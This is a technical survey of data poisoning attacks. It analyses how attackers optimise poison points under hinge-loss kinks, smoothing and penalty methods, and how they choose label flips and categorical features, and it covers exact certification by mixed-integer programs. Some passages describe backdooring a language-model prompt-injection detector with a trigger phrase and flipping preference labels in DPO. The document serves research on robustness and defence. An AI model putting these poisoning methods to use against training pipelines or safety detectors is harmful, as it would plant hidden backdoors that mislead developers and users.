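In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 900 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with eight random initialisations for each. The average success rate was 78.9%. Of the attacks, 58.7% succeeded in all eight runs, 23.9% in four to seven, and 17.4% in at most three. For the attacks that succeeded in four to seven runs, a single run could easily have given the wrong impression.

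The variation can be largest where an attack is just beginning to work. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned the training data of a small add-on for a language model that detects malicious prompts. The poison taught the model to accept such prompts if they began with a particular phrase. Lelle trained models with three seeds for each number of poisoned examples:

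| Poisoned examples | Average success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |

A larger budget can't weaken an optimal attack, so the drop at 22 reflects chance more than the strength of the best attack. Each seed determined the initial weights, the order of the data and which examples to poison, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

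*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models, found less variation when it changed the data sample. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, the median standard error over three seeds was 5.1 percentage points. A few combinations varied much more, including one with an average success rate of 63.7% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points.

Ordinary training settings can matter more than the seed. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) used the same poisoned data to train 72 language models from one family, with two learning rates (one twice the other), two budgets and two seeds. The choice of learning rate determined whether the attack succeeded.

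## What does a nonsmooth loss such as the hinge do to the attacker's gradient?

An SVM's penalty on $\|w\|^2$ ensures that only one weight vector minimizes the training objective, so the trained weights change continuously as a poison point moves. They may not change smoothly, though, because the kink in the hinge loss can produce kinks in the trained weights and then in the attacker's objective.

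### One weight and one poison point

Take an SVM with a single weight, no bias and $C=1$. The clean training set has one point, at 1 with label +1. The attacker adds a point at $p$ with label −1, and training solves

$$\min_w \; \tfrac12 w^2 + \max(0,\,1-w) + \max(0,\,1+wp).$$

The damage is the hinge loss on a validation example identical to the clean point. It equals $1-w$ because the trained $w$ never exceeds 1.

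When $p$ is a little above 0, both examples are on the sloping part of the hinge. The derivative of the training loss is $w-1+p$, and setting it to zero gives $w=1-p$. The poison point's label times its score is then $p^2-p$, which reaches 1, the kink of the hinge, at $p=(1+\sqrt5)/2\approx1.618$. As the point moves further right, training keeps it exactly at the kink, so $wp=-1$.

In the table, a point is inside the margin if its label times its score is below 1, on the margin if the product equals 1, and beyond the margin if it exceeds 1.

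| Position $p$ | Clean point | Poison point | Trained $w$ | Damage | Slope of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | On | Beyond | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| −1 to 0 | On | Inside | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| 0 to 1.618 | Inside | Inside | $1-p$ | $p$ | $1$ |
| Above 1.618 | Inside | On | $-1/p$ | $1+1/p$ | $-1/p^2$ |

The best position is 1.618, exactly on a kink. The slope is 1 just to the left of it and −0.38 just to the right, so it is never zero there. An attacker who starts at 0.5 and repeatedly moves by half the slope visits 1, 1.5, 2, 1.875, 1.733, 1.566 and 2.066, and keeps stepping back and forth across the optimum without converging.

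The slope is zero only to the left of zero, where the attack has no effect. Below −1, the model already classifies the poison point correctly by more than the required margin, so removing the point wouldn't change $w$. Between −1 and 0, the poison point pushes on the weight, but the clean point is at the kink in its own loss and cancels the push. An attacker who starts to the left of zero therefore has no gradient to follow, even though a poison point on the right could do damage of 1.618.

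Kinks cause difficulty because following the gradient uphill leads the attacker straight to one. The attacker would be unlikely to land on a kink by chance, since there are only two, at 0 and 1.618.

### Groupings of training points

With more features, the trained weights are a sum over the training points,

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i,$$

where the multiplier $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly point $i$ pulls on the model. A point inside the margin pulls with full strength, $\alpha_i=C$. A point beyond it has $\alpha_i=0$. A point on the margin can have any value in between, and training chooses the values that keep all such points on the margin. In the example with $p=2$, the clean point has a multiplier of 1 and the poison point 0.75, so $w=1-0.75\times2=-0.5$. This is why the damage falls beyond 1.618: the poison point moves further out, but its multiplier shrinks faster.

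As long as every point stays in its group, the trained weights solve a fixed set of smooth equations. When a point changes group, a different set of equations takes over, and the solution can have a kink. (It doesn't have to: the poison point changes group at −1 without affecting $w$.)

If each of 100 training points can fall into one of three groups, there are about $5\times10^{47}$ ways to group them. Most can't occur, but the number that do can still be enormous. In *An Exponential Lower Bound on the Complexity of Regularization Paths*, Gärtner, Jaggi and Maria (2009) constructed an SVM problem with $n$ training points whose solution follows a path with on the order of $2^{n/2}$ bends as a single number changes. For 102 points, that is more than 100 trillion bends. Any algorithm that lists them all needs exponential time.

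The theorem is about varying the strength of the penalty, not the position of a poison point, so it doesn't count the kinks in an attacker's objective. An objective with many kinks also need not have many local maxima. Before the theorem was proved, researchers had conjectured from experiments that the number of bends grows only linearly with the number of training points, so ordinary datasets may produce far fewer bends.

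LASSO has a similar problem, with kinks where a weight reaches or leaves zero. *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path* (2012) proves that the LASSO regularization path can also have exponentially many pieces, but adds that an approximate path needs relatively few points. An attacker who can tolerate a small error may therefore not need to find every kink.

### Complementarity conditions

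An attacker could try to avoid differentiating the solution by replacing training with its KKT conditions and giving everything to a nonlinear solver. For ridge regression, this produced one smooth equation per weight. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write out the conditions for an SVM. Let $u_i$ be the amount by which a point's label times its score exceeds 1, and $v_i$ the amount by which it falls short. Then each point must satisfy

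$$\alpha_i u_i = 0, \qquad (C-\alpha_i)\,v_i = 0,$$

with all four factors at least zero. These are complementarity conditions: in each product, at least one factor has to be zero. A point beyond the margin has $u_i>0$, so it cannot pull on the model. A point inside the margin has $v_i>0$, so it must pull with full strength. (Gosch and colleagues go on to encode each either-or choice with a binary variable.)

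These conditions cause trouble for most nonlinear solvers, which replace the constraints with linear approximations around the current point. Suppose two numbers $a\ge0$ and $b\ge0$ must satisfy $ab=0$. The permitted points form an L made up of the two half-axes. At the corner of the L, the linear approximation of $ab=0$ is $0=0$, which permits a step to $(0.1, 0.1)$ even though that point violates the original constraint.

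The rest of the L has a different problem. The theory behind these solvers usually assumes a constraint qualification, which ensures that the linear approximations describe the feasible set properly. One standard version requires a direction that keeps every equality satisfied, to first order, while moving strictly inside every inequality that holds with equality at the current point. At $(0,1)$, the equation $ab=0$ permits only directions that keep $a$ at zero, but the inequality $a\ge0$ requires one that increases $a$, so no direction meets both requirements.

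Li, Li and Zemkoho (2025), in *On Constraint Qualifications for MPECs with Applications to Bilevel Hyperparameter Optimization*, note that the two most common constraint qualifications fail at every feasible point of an MPEC, not just at corners. An optimum may then violate the KKT conditions of the combined program, which solvers use to recognise a solution, and the convergence guarantees of most standard methods may not apply.

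In the one-weight example, the best poison point is at a corner where both $\alpha=C$ and $v=0$. The combined program's KKT conditions hold there, but the multiplier for the product constraint can take any value because the constraint's gradient is zero. A solver that tries to estimate this multiplier therefore has no unique value to find.

Researchers have developed weaker constraint qualifications for programs with complementarity conditions. Li and colleagues proved that several of them hold automatically when the outer problem is to choose an SVM's penalty strength, and that stronger ones hold under extra assumptions. Poisoning is a harder problem than choosing a penalty. One of the automatic conditions follows whenever all the constraint functions are linear, but that argument fails when an attacker chooses features, because the constraints then contain products of unknowns.

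Logistic regression avoids complementarity because its loss has no kink and every training point has some influence on the model, wherever it lies. With a ridge penalty, training reduces to setting a smooth gradient to zero. The attacker's problem is still nonconvex because of the products of data and parameters that Costa and colleagues isolated.

### Holding the grouping fixed

In the first gradient attack on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues handled the kinks by assuming that no point changes group during a step. They differentiated the equations for the points on the margin and solved the resulting linear system for the rates at which the multipliers and bias change. This gives the exact gradient as long as the grouping stays the same.

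The gradient doesn't show how far the attacker can move before the grouping of training points changes, and Biggio and colleagues say this distance is hard to determine in general. They also ruled out the usual remedy of trying several step lengths, because updating the SVM after a large move may take too much computation. Their attack therefore takes small steps of fixed length and updates the trained SVM after each one.

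Biggio and colleagues start from a mislabelled example, which in the one-weight problem puts the poison point at 1, on the slope that leads to the optimum. With steps of 0.1, the point reaches 1.6. The next step, to 1.7, would lower the damage from 1.6 to 1.588, so the search stops within 2% of the best possible damage. A start on the left would fail. Biggio and colleagues warn that a poison point that starts too near the boundary of the class whose label it carries may end up beyond the margin, where progress halts because their gradient formula has the point's own multiplier as a factor, and that multiplier is zero beyond the margin.

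They checked the result on artificial data with two features by computing the damage at every position in a square. With a curved decision boundary, the attack ended at a good local maximum of the hinge loss that also had the highest classification error in the square. This is good evidence for one point in two dimensions, but much weaker evidence for images with 784 pixels, where nobody can compute the damage at every position.

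### Smoothing the hinge

Another option is to round off the kink. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) replaces the hinge loss $\max(0,1-s)$ with

$$t\,\log\bigl(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\bigr),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks to zero. The paper uses it to predict how removing a training example would change an SVM's loss on a test image of a handwritten digit. With the original hinge, the predictions were far too large. The second derivative of the hinge is zero on both sides of the kink, so it carries no information about how close an example is to it. With $t=0.001$, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining on the true hinge, and with $t=0.1$ the correlation was still 0.91. These figures come from the 100 most influential training examples for one misclassified image, though other images showed a similar trend.

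The same error appears in the one-weight problem. At $p=-0.5$, an attacker who differentiates the training equation but ignores the clean point's kink gets a slope of 1, but the true slope is 0. With the smoothed hinge, the slope is 0.27 for $t=0.1$, 0.04 for $t=0.01$ and 0.004 for $t=0.001$.

A slope of 0.27 is less accurate than one of 0.004 but more useful to the attacker, because following it leads across zero to the good positions on the right. Heavier smoothing gives the attacker more slope to follow but models the victim less faithfully. The extra slope can also point away from the optimum, as it does at $p=-2$ with $t=0.1$, where it is −0.008.

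Smoothing the loss also moves the poison point's best position. The table shows this position when the victim trains on the smoothed loss, the damage to that victim, and the damage to a victim that trains on the true hinge with the poison point in the same place.

| Smoothing $t$ | Best $p$ | Damage with smoothed loss | Damage with true hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
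| 0.01 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| 0 (no smoothing) | 1.618 | | 1.618 |

If the victim trains with the hinge loss, the attacker has to retrain on that loss before reporting the damage. The retrained figure is a valid lower bound on the maximum damage, however the attacker found the poison. Damage measured on the smoothed loss can be too low or too high, so it isn't a bound in either direction. It is too low for $t=0.1$ in the table, but too high at $p=-2$, where it is 0.16 and the damage on the true loss is zero.

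We can bound the error from smoothing in advance. The smoothed hinge exceeds the true one by at most $t\log2$ per example. If the penalty is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, the weights trained with the two losses therefore differ by at most $\sqrt{2Cnt\log 2}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For $C=1$, 100 examples and $t=0.001$, the bound is 0.37, which may be too loose to replace retraining.

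Retraining is unnecessary if the victim uses the smoothed loss, or if the attacker smooths only the gradient and already measures the damage on the true hinge after every step.

Attackers often measure damage by the validation or test loss, which stands in for the number of errors, as in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). An attack may raise this loss by making existing errors worse, without causing new ones, so the attacker must also count the errors.

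### Penalty methods

Penalty methods avoid differentiating the solution map. They let the attacker choose the weights $w$ along with the poisoned data, but charge for any failure to minimise the training loss:

$$\max_{D',\,w} \; J(w) - \rho\Bigl(L(w;D') - \min_v L(v;D')\Bigr).$$

The bracket is zero if $w$ is a training solution and positive otherwise. Methods of this kind need only first derivatives of the loss, so the hinge's missing second derivative doesn't matter.

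The weights that solve the penalised problem may not be ones that training would return. In the one-weight problem with the poison point at 1, the true solution is $w=0$ and the damage is 1. With $\rho=10$, the penalised problem gives $w=-0.1$ and overstates the damage as 1.1. Raising $\rho$ to 100 reduces the excess to 0.01, but a large penalty usually makes the problem harder to solve numerically. Here too, the attacker must retrain to find the real damage.

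The kink also limits which theoretical results apply. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset review the assumptions behind recent penalty methods. Those that don't need the inner problem to be strongly convex still require a smooth training loss and a set of permitted inner variables that doesn't depend on the outer choice. The hinge violates the first requirement. The usual way to remove the kink is to give each example an extra variable $\xi_i\ge0$ with $\xi_i \ge 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)$ and minimise the sum of these variables. That makes the objective smooth, but the constraints now contain the poisoned features, which the attacker chooses, so the second requirement fails.

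### Sampling gradients around a kink

Solla and Royset designed a method for inner problems that combine smooth functions with a kinked function made of flat pieces, such as the hinge loss or the LASSO penalty. They smooth the kinked part slightly and add a small ridge penalty. The modified problem always has exactly one solution, which is a continuous and piecewise smooth function of the attacker's choice.

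To handle the remaining kinks, the method computes gradients at several random points near the current one and finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of them. If this vector is close to zero, the method shrinks the sampling region and the modifications and continues. Otherwise, the vector gives a direction for the next step. Near $p=1.618$ in the one-weight problem, some samples have a slope of 1 and others about −0.38. Some weighted average of these slopes is zero, so the method can identify the kink as a possible optimum, whereas an ordinary gradient search would keep moving back and forth across it.

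The theory guarantees only a form of stationary point, and only under further conditions. When the smoothing is slight, every slope near $p=-2$ is zero, so the method would stop there too.

Solla and Royset tested the method on poisoning a regression model instead of an SVM. The model was an elastic net, which adds the LASSO and ridge penalties to the squared error, trained on artificial data with 50 features. The attacker tried to maximise the error on 100 validation examples by shifting the responses of all 100 training examples. The sum of squared shifts could be at most about 3% of the sum of squared responses. They ran the attack on the original problem and on a version that splits each weight into a positive and a negative part. The table shows averages over five datasets.

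| Method | Gradient samples per step | Time (seconds) | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 101 | 34.3 | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| Original problem | 5 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Split weights | 101 | 47.7 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Split weights | 5 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Best of 2,000 random attacks | | 26.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 |

The best runs roughly doubled the validation error, which was 8.48 without an attack. The convergence proof requires at least 101 samples per step, but five worked just as well and took less than a tenth of the time.

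The comparison with random search shows that the gradients are useful, but random search is a weak baseline here. The attacker chooses 100 numbers, and among 2,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, even the one closest to the best direction is typically about 70 degrees away from it. The two versions of the problem describe the same attack, yet their average errors differ by about one point, so the runs with split weights must have missed the optimum on at least one dataset. The runs that reached 17.0 may have missed it too, and the experiment includes no upper bound to check them against.

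## Why are label flips and categorical features hard to optimise?

An attacker can't make small changes to a class label, which is either +1 or −1, or to a categorical feature, such as a house's neighbourhood. At a kink, by contrast, the attacker can still move the poison point slightly to either side and compare the slopes. The attacker can differentiate the training equations as if a label were an ordinary number, but the derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and the label can only jump from one value to the other.

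The attacker is left searching through combinations. Even at 1,000 retrainings per second, trying all 17 trillion ways to flip ten of 100 labels would take about 550 years. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by checking every combination, of which there are over $7\times10^{30}$. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

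A greedy search, which repeatedly makes the best single flip, needs only 955 retrainings to choose ten flips among 100 labels, but it can fail badly when flips work only in combination.

### Two flips that only work together

Suppose a classifier gives each test point the majority label of its three nearest training points. One test point has neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the other has $a$, $b$ and $d$. All four training labels are +1. The attacker may flip two labels and wants to change both predictions.

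| Flipped labels | −1 votes at first test point | −1 votes at second test point | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $c$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ and $a$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No single flip changes a prediction, so all first flips are tied and a greedy search must choose among them arbitrarily, say at random. If it starts with $a$, it then adds $b$ and changes both predictions. If it starts with $c$, the best it can do is add $a$ or $b$, which changes only the first prediction. In a training set of 100 points, it would probably start with one of the 96 labels that affect neither test point, and then no second flip would change either prediction. It finds the best attack only 2% of the time.

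The attacker could break ties by counting −1 votes instead of changed predictions. Flipping $a$ or $b$ adds two votes, while flipping $c$ or $d$ adds one, so the greedy search now finds the right pair. But counting votes can also lead the search to the wrong pair. Suppose three more test points share the neighbour $e$, but share no other neighbours with each other or with the original test points. Flipping $e$ adds three votes and flipping $a$ adds two, so the search can choose this pair, even though it changes no predictions. Flipping $a$ and $b$ adds four votes instead of five, but changes two predictions.

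Greedy search is exact when the effects of flips simply add up, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved for a single prediction by an SVM with a small enough $C$.

### Relaxing and rounding

Another approach is to allow fractional labels, solve this easier problem (the relaxation), and then round the answer. For example, the same kind of classifier might predict labels for three test points with no neighbours in common. Nine training labels, all +1, affect these predictions, and the attacker may flip five of them. Changing a prediction takes two flips, so the best attack changes two predictions.

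Now let the attacker flip 5/9 of each label, which uses exactly five flips in total. Every test point receives 5/3 votes for −1 and 4/3 for +1, so all three predictions change. This attack isn't feasible, because an ordinary label can't be 5/9 flipped. (It could be if the victim accepted soft labels, which assign a probability to each class.)

Rounding each fraction to the nearest whole number flips all nine labels and exceeds the budget. Keeping the five largest fractions stays within the budget, but all nine are equal, so the choice of five is arbitrary. If the attacker keeps all three flips around the first test point and one around each of the others, only one prediction changes.

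The relaxed value is therefore 3, the true optimum is 2, and the rounded attack achieves 1. This order always holds, apart from possible ties. The relaxation includes every real attack, so its optimum can't be lower than the true one. A rounded attack within the budget is a real attack, so its damage after retraining can't be higher than the true optimum. But the relaxed value is a guaranteed upper bound only if it is the relaxation's global optimum. If the relaxation is nonconvex, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, where the value may be above or below the true optimum.

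An SVM's labels can be relaxed in more than one way. The attacker can split an example's weight between a copy labelled +1 and a copy labelled −1, or replace the label in the hinge loss with a number between −1 and 1. Halfway through a flip, the second method sets the label to 0, so the loss is 1 whatever the score and the example has no influence on training. With the first method, the loss at score $s$ is

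$$\tfrac12\max(0,1-s) + \tfrac12\max(0,1+s),$$

which is 1 for scores between −1 and 1 but grows outside that range, so the example still pulls large scores back. The two relaxations can have different optima even though they agree on every whole flip.

### Early attacks on support vector machines

The first label-flipping attacks on SVMs avoided searching every combination of flips in different ways. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) randomly generated a small sample of the possible sets of flips and kept the one that raised the test error most. They favoured examples that a model trained on clean data classified correctly by a wide margin, and used a random hyperplane to choose flips that would tilt the boundary in a consistent direction.

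Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's attack, ALFA, replaces the attacker's objective with a search for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. A classifier that has adapted to such labels should do badly on clean data. ALFA relaxes the flips to values between 0 and 1, then alternates between choosing the flips for a fixed classifier and retraining the classifier for fixed flips.

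When every flip uses the same amount of the budget, the relaxation makes no difference to the first step. With the classifier fixed, the effects of the flips add up, so the best choice within a whole-number budget is a set of whole flips. The method can still miss the optimal attack, because the substitute objective may not match the damage and because the alternation can stop at a combination of flips and classifier that neither step can improve alone.

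ALFA took about three seconds on 300 training examples. In one artificial dataset with 100 training examples, its 20 flips raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 5.1% to 40.8%, while random flips hardly changed it. But on some real datasets with larger budgets, simply flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary pushed the error above 50%, while ALFA stayed near 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert regard 50% as the worst outcome, since a defender could reverse the predictions of a model that is wrong more often than that. If the goal is to maximise the error rate, though, ALFA did not find the optimal flips on those datasets.

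*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; written around 2014) added two more attacks. One relaxes the labels to continuous numbers, follows the gradient while assuming that no training point changes group, and periodically converts the largest label changes into whole flips. The other, correlated clusters, grows several sets of flips at once. It tests random changes to each set by retraining, so it can find flips that work well together, but it takes much longer.

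With 20% of labels flipped on five real datasets, these two attacks, as well as ALFA and a revised version of the 2011 attack, all came close to a 50% error rate. Simple rules such as flipping the labels nearest the boundary hardly reached 30%. The correlated clusters attack was often the strongest, but ALFA and the revised 2011 attack matched it on two datasets with far less computation.

The simplest of these attacks is greedy. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes one that tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the model each time, keeps the flip that most increases the validation loss, and repeats. Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels this way takes 1,810 retrainings, while trying every set of 20 would take about $5\times10^{20}$. Ties are less of a problem than in the nearest-neighbour example because the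 validation loss varies more finely than the number of errors. But the search never reverses a flip, so it can miss the best combination. On three datasets, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5.

### Label flipping in 2025 and 2026

These attacks are still used as benchmarks. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested an SVM defence against ALFA, the revised 2011 attack and the greedy method. To train the defence, they used a faster attack that ranks training points by their SVM multipliers and flips the labels of a random selection of the top-ranked points.

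The attacks that Bal and colleagues call optimal maximise only a substitute objective, the sum of the multipliers of the flipped points. The 2011 attack favours nearly the opposite points, those beyond the margin, whose multipliers are zero. Neither ranking comes with a proof that it maximises the damage after retraining.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also uses an objective in which the effects of label flips add up. The attacker can choose new flips in every round of training, and tries to make the average gradient point away from the honest one. For logistic regression, each flip contributes a fixed amount to this goal within a round, so choosing the flips that contribute most is provably optimal for that round. It may not be optimal for the whole run, because flips in one round change the model the attacker faces in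 the next. The paper leaves the globally optimal attack to future work.

They also found that access to more examples often helped an attacker more than being allowed to flip a larger share of them. With a budget of 50 flips, an attacker who can choose from 500 examples can do at least as well in a given round as one limited to 100 of those examples, because the first attacker has all of the second's options.

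Yang and colleagues work directly with the fixed shift that each flipped preference judgment adds to the gradient. Suppose flipping three judgments would shift it by 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker needs a total shift of 8. Each judgment can be flipped only once, so the attacker should flip the first and third. If we relax the problem to allow any whole-number coefficients, another exact solution is to give the second judgment a coefficient of 2. Truncating that coefficient to 1 leaves a shift of only 4.

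Their first method discourages such solutions by minimising the squared distance from the target plus $M^2$ times the sum of squared coefficients. Using the 4 twice now gives an objective value of $4M^2$, while the correct pair gives $2M^2$. If $M$ is too large, the method flips too few labels. With $M=4$, the correct pair gives 32, but flipping only the 5 gives a lower value, $3^2+16=25$.

Their second method, a greedy one, repeatedly picks the flip whose shift is most closely aligned with the remaining distance to the target. It provably finds the right flips if there are few of them and their shifts point in sufficiently different directions. In a test on 50 human preference judgments, both methods recovered all seven flips of an attack that Yang and colleagues had planted. The first method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took 0.00014 seconds. Because an exact attack existed in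 this test, the results don't show how well the methods work when there is none.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the greedy method to test defences. A fixed budget may not be enough to reach the target, so the attacker also tries targets 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% of the way there.

Relaxing and rounding is also still used for neural networks. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor (a trigger that makes the model predict a label the attacker chose) by changing only training labels. FLIP first optimises soft labels so that training on clean images follows the path of a backdoored model, then rounds them to whole flips. In one attack meant to make the model classify trucks as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on truck images and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". An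 attacker who only relabelled trucks as deer to simplify the search would therefore have ruled out at least 291 of FLIP's flips.

### Categorical features in ridge regression

To use a category in a regression, the victim usually gives each possible value its own column. With three neighbourhoods, a house in the second one has the entries $(0,1,0)$. An attacker who chooses the neighbourhood of a poisoned house must satisfy

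$$b_1+b_2+b_3=1, \qquad b_1,b_2,b_3\in\{0,1\}.$$

A categorical feature must take exactly one of several values. Relaxing this constraint to allow fractions would permit $(0.5,0.5,0)$, which describes a house half in one neighbourhood and half in another. Şuvak and colleagues tried optimising the entries as continuous numbers and then converting them to valid categories, but this brought no improvement, so their attack left the categories unchanged.

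Guedes-Ayala and colleagues put the one-of-many constraints into the outer problem, which makes it a mixed-integer program. Linear constraints can replace a product of two 0-or-1 variables, but the products of weights and numerical features remain.

A global solver also needs limits on the weights. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues' limit can be too tight. If the only feature is 0 in every clean example, their formula forces its weight to be 0, but a poison point with a feature value of 1 can make the weight positive. A solver using this limit could therefore exclude the best attack. We can get a safe limit by comparing the trained model with one that has zero weights and an intercept of ½. If all $N$ responses are between 0 and 1, that model's squared errors add up to at most $N/4$, so the trained weights satisfy $\lambda\|w\|^2\le N/4$.

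The commercial solver Gurobi could find the optimum only for toy problems with one poison point and at most two features of each type. The house-price dataset has 19 categorical features. Even if each had only two categories, a single poison point could take any of 524,288 combinations.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. They first optimise the numerical features in batches with the categories fixed. Next, for each poison point, they compare two combinations of categories, one using the category with the largest weight for every feature and the other using the category with the smallest. They choose the combination whose prediction is further from the point's response, keep it if the attack improves, and refit the regression. They then optimise the numerical features again.

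For example, suppose the neighbourhood weights are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the house-type weights are −0.2 and 0.4, and everything else contributes 0.2 to the prediction. The two candidates have predictions of 0.9 and −0.1. If the poison point's response is 0, the attacker tries the candidate with prediction 0.9. With the weights fixed, no other combination gives this point a larger error. But the attacker wants to increase the error on clean data after the model is refitted, and another combination might do that better.

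The table shows how much the MSE rose compared with the attack by Şuvak and colleagues. The first column of gains comes from improving only the numerical features, and the second from the full algorithm. The columns come from separate experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Numerical features only | Full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 4% | 4.79% | 6.86% |
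| House prices | 8% | 5.98% | 8.81% |
| House prices | 20% | 1.68% | 4.88% |
| Health data | 4% | 0.03% | 4.17% |
| Health data | 8% | 0.03% | 2.69% |
| Health data | 20% | 0.01% | 0.89% |

The house price data has 35 numerical features, and much of the gain at the lower poisoning rates comes from optimising them better. The health data has only three numerical features and 38 categorical ones, and nearly all of the gain there comes from the rest of the algorithm. On unseen test data, the full algorithm's gains were 4.0–6.0% for house prices and 1.2–3.6% for the health data.

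The gains were much larger with a weaker ridge penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$ on house prices, they averaged 22–36% on the training data and 11–31% on the test data, depending on the poisoning rate.

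## When can the optimal attack be computed?

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could prove an attack on ridge regression optimal only in toy problems with one poison point. Exact methods have gone further when the attacker can only flip labels. Having only two possible values for each label hinders gradient ascent, but it helps a solver prove optimality because the effect of a flip can be written as linear constraints.

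### Label flips as a mixed-integer program

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, present LabelCert, a method that finds the optimal label-flipping attack on an SVM without a bias term. In this version of the SVM, the unknowns are the multipliers $\alpha_i$ instead of the weights. A kernel value $Q_{ij}$ measures the similarity between points $i$ and $j$ (for a linear SVM, it is $x_i \cdot x_j$). If $\tilde y_i$ is the label of point $i$ after the attack, the score of a test point $t$ is

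$$\sum_i \tilde y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}.$$

If this score is positive on the clean data, the attacker wants to make it as low as possible. If the lowest score within the budget is still positive, no permitted attack changes the prediction. Otherwise, the labels that produce the lowest score are a successful attack.

The first step is to replace training with its KKT conditions. As before, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the amounts by which a point's label times its score exceeds 1 or falls short of it. The conditions are

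$$\sum_j \tilde y_i \tilde y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij} - 1 = u_i - v_i, \qquad \alpha_i u_i = 0, \qquad (C-\alpha_i)\,v_i = 0,$$

with $0 \le \alpha_i \le C$ and $u_i, v_i \ge 0$. This replacement loses nothing, because training is a convex problem in the multipliers and its constraints are simple limits on each one. Several sets of multipliers may solve it, but they all give the same predictions, so the optimistic and pessimistic conventions agree.

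The second step removes the products of labels and multipliers. LabelCert introduces a new variable $z_i$ for the product $\tilde y_i \alpha_i$ and requires

$$|z_i| \le \alpha_i, \qquad z_i + C(1-\tilde y_i) \ge \alpha_i, \qquad z_i + \alpha_i \le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

If $\tilde y_i = 1$, the second inequality becomes $z_i \ge \alpha_i$, so $z_i$ must equal $\alpha_i$. If $\tilde y_i = -1$, the third becomes $z_i + \alpha_i \le 0$, so $z_i$ must equal $-\alpha_i$. The KKT conditions also contain products $\tilde y_i z_j$. Similar inequalities handle these but require $m^2$ extra variables for $m$ training labels.

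These inequalities are exact because a label is always at one end of its range. A poisoned feature can lie anywhere in its range, so the same kind of inequality can allow values other than the true product. With $C=1$, for example, if a label could be 0 and its multiplier were 0.5, their product would be 0, but the inequalities would allow any $z_i$ from −0.5 to 0.5. Costa and colleagues use inequalities of this kind for products of weights and features, so their solver has to divide the variables' ranges into ever smaller pieces to bring the allowed values closer to the true product.

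The third step deals with the complementarity conditions. A 0-or-1 variable $s_i$ decides which factor of $\alpha_i u_i$ has to be zero:

$$u_i \le M_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i \le C(1-s_i).$$

If $s_i=0$, then $u_i=0$, and if $s_i=1$, then $\alpha_i=0$. A second binary variable similarly forces one factor of $(C-\alpha_i)v_i$ to be zero. A safe value for the constant $M_i$ is easy to find here because the absolute value of training point $i$'s score is at most $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$. Sabanayagam and colleagues can therefore use $M_i = C\sum_j|Q_{ij}| - 1$ for $u_i$ and $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}| + 1$ for $v_i$.

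The result is a mixed-integer linear program with $3m$ binary variables. Each label has one for the flip and two for the complementarity conditions. A solver starts with the bound from the relaxation. It then fixes some of the binary variables at 0 or 1, computes a new bound for each case, and discards every case whose bound is no better than an attack it has already found. When no cases remain, it has proved that the best attack it found is optimal. This can take exponential time, but the reformulation lets the solver skip many combinations of flips.

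### The link to wide neural networks

LabelCert covers neural networks through the neural tangent kernel. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the network's output for example $i$ with respect to the weights. The kernel value $Q_{ij}$ is the average of $g_i \cdot g_j$ over random initial weights. It is large if a small training step on example $j$ would change the output for example $i$ a lot.

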